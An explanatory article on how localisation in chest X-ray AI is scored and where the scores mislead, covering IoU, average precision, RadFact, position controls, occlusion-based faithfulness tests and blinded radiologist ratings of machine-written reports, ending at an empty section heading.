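Large findings are easier to hit by luck. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) reports box sizes for MS-CXR, a set of Boston X-rays with boxes marking the area each phrase describes. The average box covers 17% of the image for cardiomegaly and 5% for pneumothorax, so a pixel chosen at random would land in a cardiomegaly box more than three times as often as in a pneumothorax box.

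Average precision (AP) also takes the model's confidence into account. Software sorts the predicted boxes from most to least confident and marks each as a hit or a false alarm, using an IoU threshold. At every hit it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that were hits. With N true findings:

AP = (sum of the precisions at each hit) / N

Suppose there are three nodules, and the model's boxes, in order of confidence, are a hit, a false alarm and a hit. The precisions at the hits are 1/1 and 2/3, the missed nodule adds zero, and AP is (1 + 0.67)/3 = 0.56. Mean average precision averages this over types of finding and often over several IoU thresholds. *ChEX* (Müller, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2024) used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.1, a well-centred box can have nearly ten times the area of the correct box and still count as a hit. On MS-CXR, the ChEX model matched the specialised model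 TransVG on mean average precision (44.5 against 44.1 out of 100) but scored lower on mean IoU (47.5 against 53.5).

Contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) scores a heat map without turning it into a box. It compares the average heat inside the true box with the average outside, relative to how much the heat varies:

CNR = |μ_in − μ_out| / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)

If a map averages 0.7 inside the finding and 0.3 outside, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both, its CNR is 0.4/√0.08 = 1.41. CNR uses the absolute difference between the averages, so a map that averages 0.3 inside and 0.7 outside also scores 1.41, although it highlights the area outside the finding more than the finding itself.

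CNR and IoU can move in opposite directions. In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) sharpened heat maps from an image-generating model. For atelectasis, CNR rose from 1.69 to 1.78 while mean IoU fell from 0.58 to 0.55. IoU requires a cut-off to turn the heat map into a region, and the team suspects this step discards some of the improvement.

### Which boxes enter the average

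If a model locates one of ten findings, with an IoU of 0.8, its mean IoU is 0.8 when researchers average only over hits. The mean is 0.08 when they average over all ten findings and count each miss as 0.

Nguyen, Pham and Nguyen (2025), in *VinDr-CXR-VQA*, trained MedGemma to answer questions about chest X-rays and to give a box with its answer. They counted a predicted box as a hit if its IoU with any true box was at least 0.3. They report a mean IoU of 0.615 over hits only. The mean over all predictions was 0.133. The model found 9% of the true boxes, so if each missed true box counted as 0, the mean over true boxes would be roughly 0.06.

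The comparison with the untrained model is also flawed. It compares 0.615 with 0.036, supposedly also an average over hits, but every hit has an IoU of at least 0.3, so their average cannot be 0.036. That number equals the untrained model's average over all predictions. On that basis, the score rises from 0.036 to 0.133, a real but much smaller improvement.

The score also depends on the IoU threshold. Nguyen and colleagues found at least one box with an IoU of 0.3 or more in 48.6% of images, but only 22.8% had one at 0.5 or more. Both tests are lenient, because an image needs only one good box to pass and the images have 8.3 true boxes on average.

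Merging boxes before scoring can turn failure into success. If a model covers the 100 by 100 finding with four separate 50 by 50 tiles, each tile scored alone has an IoU of 0.25 and fails at either threshold. Merged into one region, the tiles have an IoU of 1. Müller and colleagues merged the boxes for each sentence before computing mean IoU. They also scored an older model, BioViL, twice on the same phrases. It reached 22.8 when they used its heat map as a mask and 28.6 when they first converted the map to boxes.

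Radiologists on different projects draw tighter or looser boxes, so the team also multiplied the size of every predicted box by a constant chosen on validation data. For disease detection, they chose a separate constant for each disease. If a model's boxes are all well centred but each side is twice as long as it should be, halving the sides raises the IoU from 0.25 to 1. The team adjusted the rival models' boxes too, which keeps the comparison fair. But the score then measures corrected boxes, and a hospital without its own X-rays marked with boxes would have no way to choose the constant.

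Finally, the choice of test phrases changes the score. Bannur and colleagues list two published mean IoUs for TransVG on MS-CXR, 58.9 on phrases with a single box and 53.5 on a set that included phrases with several boxes. Different teams trained the two versions, so the choice of phrases may not explain the whole gap.

### How radiologists drew the reference boxes

MS-CXR contains 1,162 phrases from Boston reports, covering eight conditions. Board-certified radiologists drew at least one box for every phrase, so the set cannot be used to test whether a model leaves an image unmarked when it should.

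*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 4,555 studies from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, built for complete grounded reports. GPT-4 split the Spanish reports into sentences with one finding each and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists then drew the boxes, with two working independently on each positive finding. They could see the report and an earlier X-ray if there was one, but could not adjust the image's contrast. The team left out studies in which a finding could be judged only from a side view.

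For each finding, software chose one of two radiologists' sets of boxes as the official answer. If only one radiologist had drawn any boxes, it used those. Otherwise it preferred boxes that lay at least 80% inside the other radiologist's, on the assumption that they were more precise. After that it favoured senior radiologists, then more boxes, then a smaller total area, and it chose at random for the last 7%. The official boxes therefore tend to be tight. Because of the 1/r limit, a model that draws looser boxes scores lower, even when one of the radiologists drew the same loose boxes.

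The second radiologist's boxes had a median IoU of only 0.53 with the official ones, so at a threshold of 0.5 a radiologist would fail on a large share of the findings. Some of the disagreement is about style. For scattered shadows in the lungs, Coelho de Castro and colleagues saw radiologists draw many small boxes in some cases and one large box in others.

A tube's box is large because it has to enclose the tube's whole length. A model can therefore match the box well without locating the tip, the part that matters most for a feeding tube.

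The radiologists drew no boxes for diffuse findings that would fill more than half the image, and 11.7% of the positive findings have no box. The 3,422 sentences that rule something out also have no box, so about one in five sentences without a box describes a finding that is present.

VinDr-CXR has 18,000 front-view X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, with boxes for 22 types of finding. The boxes are labelled with finding names such as "lung opacity" instead of phrases from a report, so a model gets no words like "small" or "left" to help it locate the finding. The training set keeps each radiologist's boxes separate, and only the test set merges them. Some of the 8.3 boxes per image in *VinDr-CXR-VQA* are therefore probably duplicates of the same finding, which would make its recall of 9% an underestimate.

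### Phrases with several boxes, or none

Many phrase-grounding models always return exactly one box, so they cannot mark "bilateral pleural effusions" separately. Suppose the two true boxes are 100 by 100 pixels each, side by side with a gap of 300 pixels. A single box that spans both covers 500 by 100 pixels, and its IoU with the two merged boxes is 20,000/50,000 = 0.40. A box around the left effusion alone misses the right one but scores higher, with an IoU of 10,000/20,000 = 0.50, which passes the usual threshold.

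For the phrase "no effusion", any box is wrong. If the model correctly draws none, IoU is 0/0, which is undefined. Researchers have usually removed such phrases from their tests, although real reports contain many of them.

Zhang and colleagues propose four scores that cover these cases:

- Negative accuracy is the share of phrases with no true box for which the model draws none. It measures abstention.
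- Exact-set precision counts a phrase as correct only if every predicted box pairs with a different true box at an IoU of 0.5 or more, with none left over on either side. Drawing no box is correct if there is no true box.
- Centre-hit F1 is an F1 score in which a predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies inside the true region.
- Mask IoU accuracy merges all boxes for a phrase and counts the phrase as correct if the merged regions have an IoU of at least 0.5.

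The next table gives results, out of 100, for the 2,112 test phrases of PadChest-GR. MedGrounder is the team's own model, which can return up to five boxes or none. MAIRA-2 is in its grounded-report mode.

| Score | TransVG | MAIRA-2 | MedGrounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative accuracy | 0 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| Exact set, one true box | 54.4 | 45.8 | 47.6 |
| Exact set, several true boxes | 0 | 14.9 | 24.5 |
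| Exact set, all phrases | 25.3 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| Centre-hit F1, all phrases | 56.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| Mask IoU accuracy, all phrases | 44.1 | 43.9 | 46.6 |

TransVG always draws one box. It would rank first of the three in a test limited to single-box phrases, but it fails on all other phrases. Even MedGrounder gets the complete set of boxes right for only a quarter of the phrases with several boxes.

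The exact-set score can also mislead, because about 41% of the phrases have no true box, so a program that never draws anything scores about 41. Zhang and colleagues showed this by accident when they trained a version of their model without its first training stage. It drew almost no boxes and had a centre-hit F1 of 1.5 and a negative accuracy of 99.8, yet its exact-set score was 41.3, well above TransVG's 25.3.

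Results also vary by disease. On MS-CXR, MedGrounder's exact-set score was 100 for cardiomegaly, 39 for pneumothorax and 17 for lung opacity. For consolidation, it scored 40 on exact sets but 91 on centre hits, so most boxes were in the right area, but their extent or number was often wrong. The perfect score for cardiomegaly is weak evidence of skill because the heart is in much the same place on every X-ray. A fair test would include a position control, which is a box of the same size placed without looking for the finding.

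Differences in how boxes are drawn can make extra training data harmful. When MedGrounder was trained on PadChest-GR as well as MS-CXR, its exact-set score on MS-CXR fell from 50 to 14 for pleural effusion and from 63 to 38 for atelectasis. The two collections place the boxes for these conditions in noticeably different positions. For cardiomegaly, where the boxes agree, the score stayed at 100. The groups are small, with 176 test phrases spread over eight conditions.

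### RadFact: text and location together

Bannur and colleagues developed RadFact to score the sentences of a grounded report together with their boxes. It splits each report into sentences with one finding each. A language model, Llama 3 in their work, decides whether each generated sentence follows from the reference report and lists the reference sentences that support it. "Bilateral pleural effusions", for example, needs support for both the left and the right side. Llama 3 made the correct decision for 92% of test sentences.

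If a supported sentence has boxes, software checks whether at least half of their area lies inside the boxes of the supporting sentences. This gives three kinds of precision:

- logical precision = supported sentences / all generated sentences
- grounding precision = supported sentences with correct boxes / supported sentences with boxes
- spatial precision = supported sentences with correct boxes / all sentences with boxes

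Suppose a model writes five sentences. One is "no pneumothorax", which has no box and is supported by the reference. The other four have boxes. The reference supports three of them, and two of those three have their boxes in the right place. Logical precision covers all five sentences and is 4/5 = 0.80. Grounding precision covers only the three supported sentences with boxes and is 2/3 = 0.67. Spatial precision covers all four sentences with boxes and is 2/4 = 0.50. To compute recall, RadFact swaps the two reports and checks the reference sentences against the generated ones.

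The location test for precision divides the area of overlap by the area of the predicted box, with a threshold of 0.5. The 50 by 50 box from the first example passes with 1.0, as would a single dot anywhere inside the finding, while the 200 by 200 box fails with 0.25. The recall test divides by the area of the reference box instead, so the large box passes and the small one fails. A box around the whole image would always pass the recall test. Precision and recall therefore need to be read together. On GR-Bench, MAIRA-2's grounding recall was 91% and its grounding precision 69%. Oversized boxes would produce this pattern. On PadChest-GR the two were closer, at 77% and 80%.

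Grounding precision can also rise when a model gets worse, because the score leaves out unsupported sentences, much as an average over hits leaves out misses. Bannur and colleagues retrained an earlier version of MAIRA-2 without ordinary report-writing examples. Logical precision fell from 73.5% to 68.9% and logical recall from 72.4% to 64.9%, but grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. The team's explanation is that the model wrote fewer correct sentences but placed their boxes more accurately.

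Zhang and colleagues saw a similar split when they used MedGrounder to add boxes to reports from other models. In a small test on 38 cases, text from CXRMate-RRG24 gave a grounding F1 of 97 and a spatial F1 of 42, while text from MAIRA-2 gave 95 and 54. MedGrounder drew the boxes in both cases, so the higher spatial F1 came from MAIRA-2's better text.

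## Experiments testing whether location scores measure localisation

A pleural effusion, like an enlarged heart, has a predictable position. In a standing patient it usually collects at the bottom of the lung, so a program could draw a box there without using the X-ray and often be roughly right. The box would get a respectable score despite containing no information about the patient.

Position controls are boxes of the same size as the model's, placed without looking for the finding. They measure how much of a location score can be earned without locating anything. If the model's boxes hit 80 of 100 effusions and the control boxes hit 75, the model has shown little skill at locating effusions. If the control boxes hit only 20, the model's 80 hits would be convincing evidence of that skill.

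### Class activation maps

The most detailed work with position controls on chest X-rays uses class activation maps, an older way to get a location from a network trained only to name findings. The network computes many feature maps, which are coarse grids (7 by 7 cells here) that record how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the image. It averages each grid to a single number, and its score for "effusion" is a weighted sum of those averages. A class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately:

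value at a cell = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + wₖ × feature k

Cells with high values contributed most to the effusion score. Grad-CAM, the gradient-weighted variant, also works for networks that do not end in such a simple sum. It replaces the weights with averaged gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a feature became slightly stronger. With either method, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, keeps the area where values exceed a cut-off and draws a box around it.

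### The same box in a different place

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested both methods on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 front-view X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software extracted its 14 labels from the original reports. The collection also includes 984 boxes marking eight of the findings on 880 images. One radiologist drew each box, knowing which finding to look for.

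Qiu trained three classifiers, three times each, and compared every predicted box with three controls: the same box shifted, placed at random, or fixed at the centre of the image. For each finding, only the strongest control counted. In the main test, a predicted box was a hit if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologist's box. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the predicted boxes were large. The median class activation box had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, so at most 17% of it could lie inside the radiologist's box.

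The table gives results for one of the classifiers, DenseNet-121, averaged over findings. The last column leaves out findings for which the control did about as well as possible. CheXlocalize, the second collection, has radiologists' outlines of ten findings on Stanford X-rays. Qiu converted these outlines into 2,744 boxes on 584 images.

| Collection | Method | Hit rate | Strongest control | Findings where the method beat the control |
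|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Class activation map | 0.490 | 0.392 | 2 of 7 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Grad-CAM | 0.547 | 0.406 | 3 of 7 |
| CheXlocalize | Class activation map | 0.653 | 0.606 | 2 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize | Grad-CAM | 0.598 | 0.606 | 2 of 8 |

On ChestX-ray14, the controls reach 80% of the class activation score and 74% of the Grad-CAM score. A fixed box hits every time for cardiomegaly, so the score for that condition cannot measure localisation. Excluding cardiomegaly lowers the class activation average from 0.490 to 0.417. The method's lead over its control is concentrated in a few findings, with effusion alone providing 46% of it. Class activation maps did not beat the control for infiltration (a loose term for a pale area in the lung), nodules or pneumonia.

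The two methods beat their controls on two to four of the seven findings across all three classifiers and when IoU was used as an alternative measure. These counts are probably slightly too low, because picking the strongest of three controls after seeing the results makes the test stricter than usual.

A low score can still be evidence of localisation. Grad-CAM hit only about 10 of the 79 nodules, but in each training run it hit seven to ten that the control missed, and the control hit none that Grad-CAM missed. Ranking findings by hit rate would put nodules near the bottom and cardiomegaly at the top, although only the nodule result shows that the method found anything.

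On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM scored 0.009 below its control. Results varied by more than that between training runs, so the evidence supports the claim that Grad-CAM was no better than the control, but not that it was worse.

### Radiologists against the same controls

Failing to beat a position control would mean little if nobody could beat one. CheXlocalize can be used to test whether radiologists can, because two separate groups of them outlined the findings on its test images. Saporta and colleagues introduced the collection in 2022 to compare heat maps with radiologists, and the heat maps performed worse. According to Qiu, no one had then compared the radiologists with a position control.

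Qiu treated the outlines from three radiologists as predictions and those from two others as the reference. The three radiologists beat their controls on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on scoring choices. With IoU as the measure, they beat the controls on seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the groups, using the pair's outlines as the predictions, the count fell to four of eight.

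The two results differ because of the size of the outlines, not the radiologists' skill. The group of three drew tighter outlines, with a median of 68% of the area the pair marked, and a small box has a weak control because it is easy to move off the target. The comparison also includes only findings that both groups marked, which excludes cases where they disagreed about whether a finding was present. The experiment therefore shows that people can beat the controls, but it gives only a rough idea of how far heat maps are behind radiologists. With the same measure, class activation maps beat their controls on three of eight findings, one fewer than the radiologists in the swapped version.

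### Cut-offs and box rules

The cut-off that turns a heat map into a box also has a large effect. Raising it shrinks the box without changing the map. These are class activation results for all 984 boxes on ChestX-ray14:

| Cut-off | Median area relative to the radiologist's box | Hits at IoU 0.1 | Hits at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.9 times | 0.527 | 0.141 |
| 0.70 | 2.1 times | 0.588 | 0.071 |
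| 0.75 | 1.5 times | 0.586 | 0.059 |

A higher cut-off improves the lenient score and more than halves the strict one. Presumably most of the strict hits were on hearts and other large findings, which a large box fits well. A researcher comparing a new method with class activation maps could make the older method look better or worse just by choosing the cut-off.

Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which records how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. A network trained without disease labels produces this second map. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, PACE hit 63.6% of the boxes, compared with 56.9% for Grad-CAM, and it beat its position controls on five or six of the seven findings.

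PACE's lead depends on how the software draws the box when several separate areas exceed the cut-off. The usual rule keeps only the largest area. If the software keeps the area with the hottest point, or draws one box around all the areas, PACE falls to 0.420 or 0.440, below both standard methods. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM change by about 0.02 or less, since their heat mostly forms one area. Papers rarely state which rule they used.

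With the settings from ChestX-ray14, PACE scored 0.056 lower than class activation maps on CheXlocalize at IoU 0.1. After Qiu adjusted the cut-offs so that all methods drew boxes of similar size, PACE scored 0.013 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Qiu chose PACE's design using the same ChestX-ray14 boxes later used to score it. This weakens the case for PACE but not for the position controls, since the two standard methods are much older. A more important limit is that the work comes from one author and tests classifiers trained without boxes. Phrase-grounding models learn from boxes and may do much better against a position control, but they may also learn the usual positions more thoroughly.

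### Whether the marked region drove the output

A box that scores higher than every control may still not explain the model's output. Suppose a classifier has learned that patients with a chest drain usually have a pneumothorax, and it reports a pneumothorax because it detects the drain. A box around the pneumothorax would get a perfect overlap score, but the classifier would miss a pneumothorax in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet.

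Faithfulness means that the marked region is the one the model's output depended on. Researchers usually test it by occlusion. They divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, cover one patch with grey, run the model again and record how much its score changes. Repeating this for all 256 patches gives a map of how much each one affected the score. They then compare this map with the heat map using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

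On ChestX-ray14 with DenseNet-121, Qiu found correlations of 0.22 for class activation maps, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE. The order was the same for the other two classifiers and on CheXlocalize. PACE had the best overlap at the lenient threshold but was the least faithful, because it relies on a second network that the classifier never uses. It boosts patches that look unusual even if covering them would leave the classifier's score unchanged. This helps find disease but makes the map a worse guide to what the classifier did.

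Even the best of these correlations is low, although occlusion is an imperfect standard. Covering one small patch of a large effusion leaves most of it visible, so the score may hardly change even if the classifier depends on the effusion.

Location scores may also be a poor guide to usefulness. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that IoU and pointing-game scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged a classifier's answers on everyday photographs.

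### Attention maps from vision-language models

The usual heat map for a vision-language model shows attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch contributes to computing the next word. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested such maps on yes-or-no questions about X-rays.

One experiment used 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, to compare MedGemma's high-attention area with the radiologist's box and with boxes placed elsewhere. The overlap score was 0.037 for the radiologist's box, 0.042 for a shifted box and 0.048 to 0.052 for random boxes. The attention map therefore marked the finding no better than it marked other places.

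In the occlusion test, the correlation between how much attention a patch received and how much it mattered to the model's output was −0.10 for MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. On a second collection, from Vietnam, MedGemma's correlation was +0.06, so it is safer to conclude that attention and importance are nearly unrelated than that they are opposed. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14 on PadChest, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so the image had almost no effect for a heat map to explain.

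MedGemma used the finding more than its attention map suggested, so a misleading attention map does not prove that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. In the occlusion test, patches inside the radiologist's box accounted for about 15% of the total effect but received 9% of the attention.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the tests that the vision-language models failed. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because on CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM placed 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines for one of the classifiers, while a fine-tuned MedGemma placed 21.4% of its attention there. Qiu cites the classifier's figure, as 0.209, as an occlusion correlation and presents a similar value as a reproduction of it, but the two numbers measure different things. Qiu's own positive correlations are still evidence that classifier heat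 maps can pass an occlusion test, at least weakly.

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly and used an image editor to remove the finding from the X-ray. They kept a case only if this edit reversed the answer and editing the rest of the image did not. This left 3,940 cases across six models in which the marked region had driven the answer, so a faithful attribution method should point to that region.

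None of the 11 existing methods did so reliably. For direct answers on the Vietnamese X-rays, an occlusion-based method had the best mean IoU, at 13.6%. Gradient-weighted attention always included the whole reference box because it marked most of the image, but on average less than 8% of the marked area was inside the box.

The team's own method, MedFocus, covers up whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and picks the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It reached a mean IoU of 54.3% on Chest ImaGenome, against 39.2% for the next best method. But Chest ImaGenome's reference boxes are also anatomical regions, and MedFocus takes its list of regions from the same source. On the Vietnamese X-rays, where radiologists drew boxes around the findings, it led by only 14.9% to 13.6%.

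### Covering the finding

Because of its selection, that experiment does not show how often a correct answer depends on the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on 452 X-rays from MS-CXR, using the same yes-or-no questions as in their image swaps. They blacked out either the radiologist's box or an area of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed.

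| System | Finding covered | Other area covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Covering the finding changed more answers than covering another area, so all four systems used the marked region to some extent. But at least two thirds of the correct answers stayed the same with the finding hidden. The rates were similar for findings with only one box, so the second box that remained visible for some findings does not explain this result.

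The test can err in both directions. A black rectangle the size of an enlarged heart still shows the heart's size, so the model may still have valid evidence for a correct "yes". When a disease affects both lungs, the mirror-image area may also contain disease. Covering that area changed a third or more of the answers about edema, compared with roughly 10% to 15% of answers overall.

Results also varied greatly by finding. When the team covered the heart in patients with cardiomegaly, Gemma 4 changed 48% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL only 3%. For lung opacity, no system changed more than 4%. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region, so a user could not use confidence to identify the well-founded answers.

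### Comparison with radiologists' eye movements

Radiologists' eye movements provide another reference for location. Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen (2025), in *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models*, used eye-tracking recordings of radiologists dictating reports. For each sentence, software collected the points where the gaze rested, from 1.5 seconds before the sentence began until it ended. It weighted these points by duration and drew a box around the areas viewed longest. These gaze boxes contained 75% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

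The team compared MedRPG, a phrase-grounding model, with YOLOv5, an object detector that receives only the image and must find and name the abnormalities itself. On average, 48% of the area of MedRPG's boxes lay inside the gaze box, compared with 26% for YOLOv5. Mean IoU with the radiologists' abnormality boxes was 36% for MedRPG and 20% for YOLOv5.

Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen conclude that text improves localisation and makes the model more explainable. The first conclusion is plausible, but MedRPG and the detector had different tasks. MedRPG received a sentence that named the finding and often its side, and it always drew a box. The detector could miss the finding, and scored 0 on several rare findings, including pneumothorax. For an enlarged heart, which is easy to locate from its usual position, the two models scored nearly the same, 77% and 73%.

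The second conclusion does not follow. Gaze boxes show where a radiologist looked, not what drove the model's output, so agreement with them is another kind of overlap. There was also no control for position, which matters because a box at the lung base will often fall where a radiologist looked for an effusion.

### Changing the image or the phrase

A more direct test of a phrase-grounding model would keep the X-ray the same and change the phrase. If a patient has effusions on both sides, changing "left" to "right" should move the box across the chest. If only the left side has an effusion, the model should return no box after the change. Few experiments like this exist, and there seems to be no published one that swaps "left" and "right" in phrases for chest X-rays.

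The closest experiment mirrored the X-ray instead. Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert (2026), in *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, asked models to locate named body parts in images with left and right reversed. RadVLM had a mean IoU of 0.60 on ordinary images but only 0.108 on mirrored ones. For almost every structure with "left" or "right" in its name, including both lungs, it scored 0.00 or 0.01, evidently because it drew the boxes on the side where the structure appears in ordinary images.

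RadVLM still scored well on some large structures near the midline in mirrored images (0.74 for the spine and 0.59 for the heart), but it scored only 0.05 for the point where the windpipe divides. The heart's score is not good evidence that RadVLM recognised it, because a box in the heart's usual place would still overlap a mirrored heart. AnatomiX, the team's own model, scored 0.71 on mirrored images, almost the same as on normal ones. It uses a separate module to locate 36 body parts before passing them to the language model.

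This is strong evidence that RadVLM relies on position, although it comes from the developers of a competing model. The test is also extreme, because a mirrored chest X-ray normally means a display error or a rare condition in which the organs are reversed. Relying on the usual side works for nearly everyone else. The detailed scores are for body parts, so they do not measure how often RadVLM puts a real effusion on the wrong side of an ordinary X-ray.

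False phrases have received even less attention. Zhang and colleagues compared the designs of 11 models and found that only two, MAIRA-2 and their own MedGrounder, can decline to draw a box. A model that always draws a box will draw one for every false phrase, so its result on a false-phrase test is known in advance.

The high negative accuracy of those two models on PadChest-GR, around 90%, does not show that they use the image to decide when a phrase needs no box. The phrases without boxes in that test are mostly true statements such as "no pneumothorax", and a model can learn from the wording alone that they need no box. A real test would use a phrase such as "right pleural effusion" for a patient who has none, so that the model could detect the error only from the image.

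*Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (2024) describes a model designed for this problem, which judges whether a reported finding is real or fake and also gives its location. The paper compares it with MedRPG only on location, so it doesn't show how an ordinary grounding model responds to a false phrase. This matters most when one model adds boxes to another model's report. If the report includes an invented effusion, the grounding model may well put a box at the bottom of the lung, where a real effusion would be.

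## Blinded radiologist ratings of machine-written reports

A radiologist who reads a report next to the X-ray has a fair chance of catching an invented effusion that a text score or a grounding model would miss. Researchers therefore ask radiologists to rate machine-written reports, often mixed with reports that other radiologists wrote in ordinary work. In a blinded study, the raters don't know which reports came from a model. This matters because raters may be prejudiced. *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation* (Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues, 2023) found bias among radiologists who rated an early GPT-4 model.

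Including radiologist-written reports matters as much as blinding the raters. Raters find many errors in those reports too, so a model's error rate means little unless the same raters also score radiologists' reports.

### The RADPEER scale

The American College of Radiology developed RADPEER so that radiologists could check one another's work. A second radiologist looks at the images and scores the first one's report:

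| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be clinically significant |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be clinically significant |
| 3a | Unacceptable miss, unlikely to be clinically significant |
| 3b | Unacceptable miss, likely to be clinically significant |

Radiologists use their own judgement to choose a number for how excusable the miss is and a letter for how much it matters to the patient. Missing a faint nodule hidden behind the collarbone might be a 2b, and missing a large pneumothorax would be a 3b.

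### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison of this kind in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*. They studied 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. For each patient, five models each wrote a report from one front-view X-ray, without clinical information or earlier images. Three thoracic radiologists then rated the five machine-written reports and the original report in random order, without knowing the source, which gave 1,434 ratings per source.

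The raters also judged whether each report was acceptable for clinical use, whether its language was clear, and whether it included a hallucination. All figures except the word counts are percentages of ratings.

| Source | Median words | 3b | 2b or 3b | Acceptable, at most minor edits | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 | 82.9 |
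| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9 | 30.3 | 74.3 | 0.1 | 78.1 |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 5.4 | 69.7 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5 | 36.8 | 65.6 | 17.4 | 78.4 |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9 | 38.4 | 63.7 | 12.3 | 88.4 |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 41.1 | 11.0 | 88.0 |

AIRead, a closed, research-only model from a Korean company, had fewer than half as many 3b misses as the radiologists. The other four models, whose weights are public, all had more than the radiologists. Lingshu had the most, with a 3b miss in 43.0% of ratings, yet raters called its language clear more often than the radiologists'. Clear writing is therefore not a reliable sign that a report is accurate.

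One patient, a 26-year-old man with chest pain, had a large pneumothorax on the right. Lingshu's report missed it. MedVersa's report described it but added a statement about communication with a physician, which the model could not have had any information about. MedGemma's report also identified the pneumothorax but described the lung squeezed by the trapped air as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation.

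Lim and colleagues counted as hallucinations only statements that nobody could derive from a single front view, such as comparisons, measurements or patient history. Under this definition, an invented pneumothorax is a false positive rather than a hallucination, so AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% doesn't mean that it rarely invents disease. The radiologists' rate was near zero partly because the team had excluded patients whose original reports made comparisons. MAIRA-2 had the highest rate, probably because all its usual inputs except the front view were blank.

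### Why the radiologists' reports scored poorly

Korean emergency reports are usually concise, and half of the radiologists' reports had five words or fewer, which is too short to list every finding. The radiologists may have seen some of the findings that the raters counted as missed but judged them not worth mentioning.

The CT results partly support this. After the ratings, Lim and colleagues had radiologists review the CT scans, and software extracted the findings from each report. The next table gives the number of patients whose report correctly mentioned a finding, followed by the number of false alarms.

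| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 / 33 | 200 / 65 | 197 / 116 | 42 / 24 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 / 7 | 138 / 22 | 145 / 69 | 43 / 27 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 / 11 | 41 / 46 | 30 / 63 | 1 / 2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 75 | 16 / 7 | 65 / 89 | 55 / 76 | 65 / 155 |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 2 / 9 | 0 / 2 |

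Radiologists mentioned an enlarged heart in only 16 of 75 patients, although it is one of the easiest findings to see. They probably left it out on purpose in many cases. No emergency radiologist would leave out a pneumothorax on purpose, and the radiologists found as many of those as AIRead did, with one false alarm to AIRead's none. Deliberate omission is a less likely explanation for the effusions and lung opacities they didn't report, and AIRead found many more of both. It also raised more false alarms. For lung opacity, it correctly identified 44 more patients than the radiologists did and wrongly flagged 32 more.

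Working conditions may also have played a part. Residents wrote most of the reports before March 2024. After that, during a nationwide strike by junior doctors, board-certified radiologists covered the emergency department on top of their normal duties. Their reports had a 3b rate of 15.8%, compared with 13.3% for the earlier period. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen the CT before they finished the X-ray report, which would have helped them.

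AIRead had other advantages. The paper's five authors, three of whom were the raters, list its developer, Soombit.ai, among their affiliations. As Lim and colleagues explain, the training data came partly from 11 large Korean hospitals, so the model had probably learned the brief style that Korean raters prefer. Blinding protects against deliberate favouritism, but it can't have been complete, because one model's reports ran to 275 words and the radiologists' reports ran to five.

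RADPEER can also favour long reports, because a report that lists many possible diseases is less likely to miss one. MedGemma's rate of 2b and 3b misses together was slightly below the radiologists', though its rate of 3b misses alone was higher than theirs. Lim and colleagues note that MedGemma's long reports did well on RADPEER but were harder to use.

### How often the raters agreed

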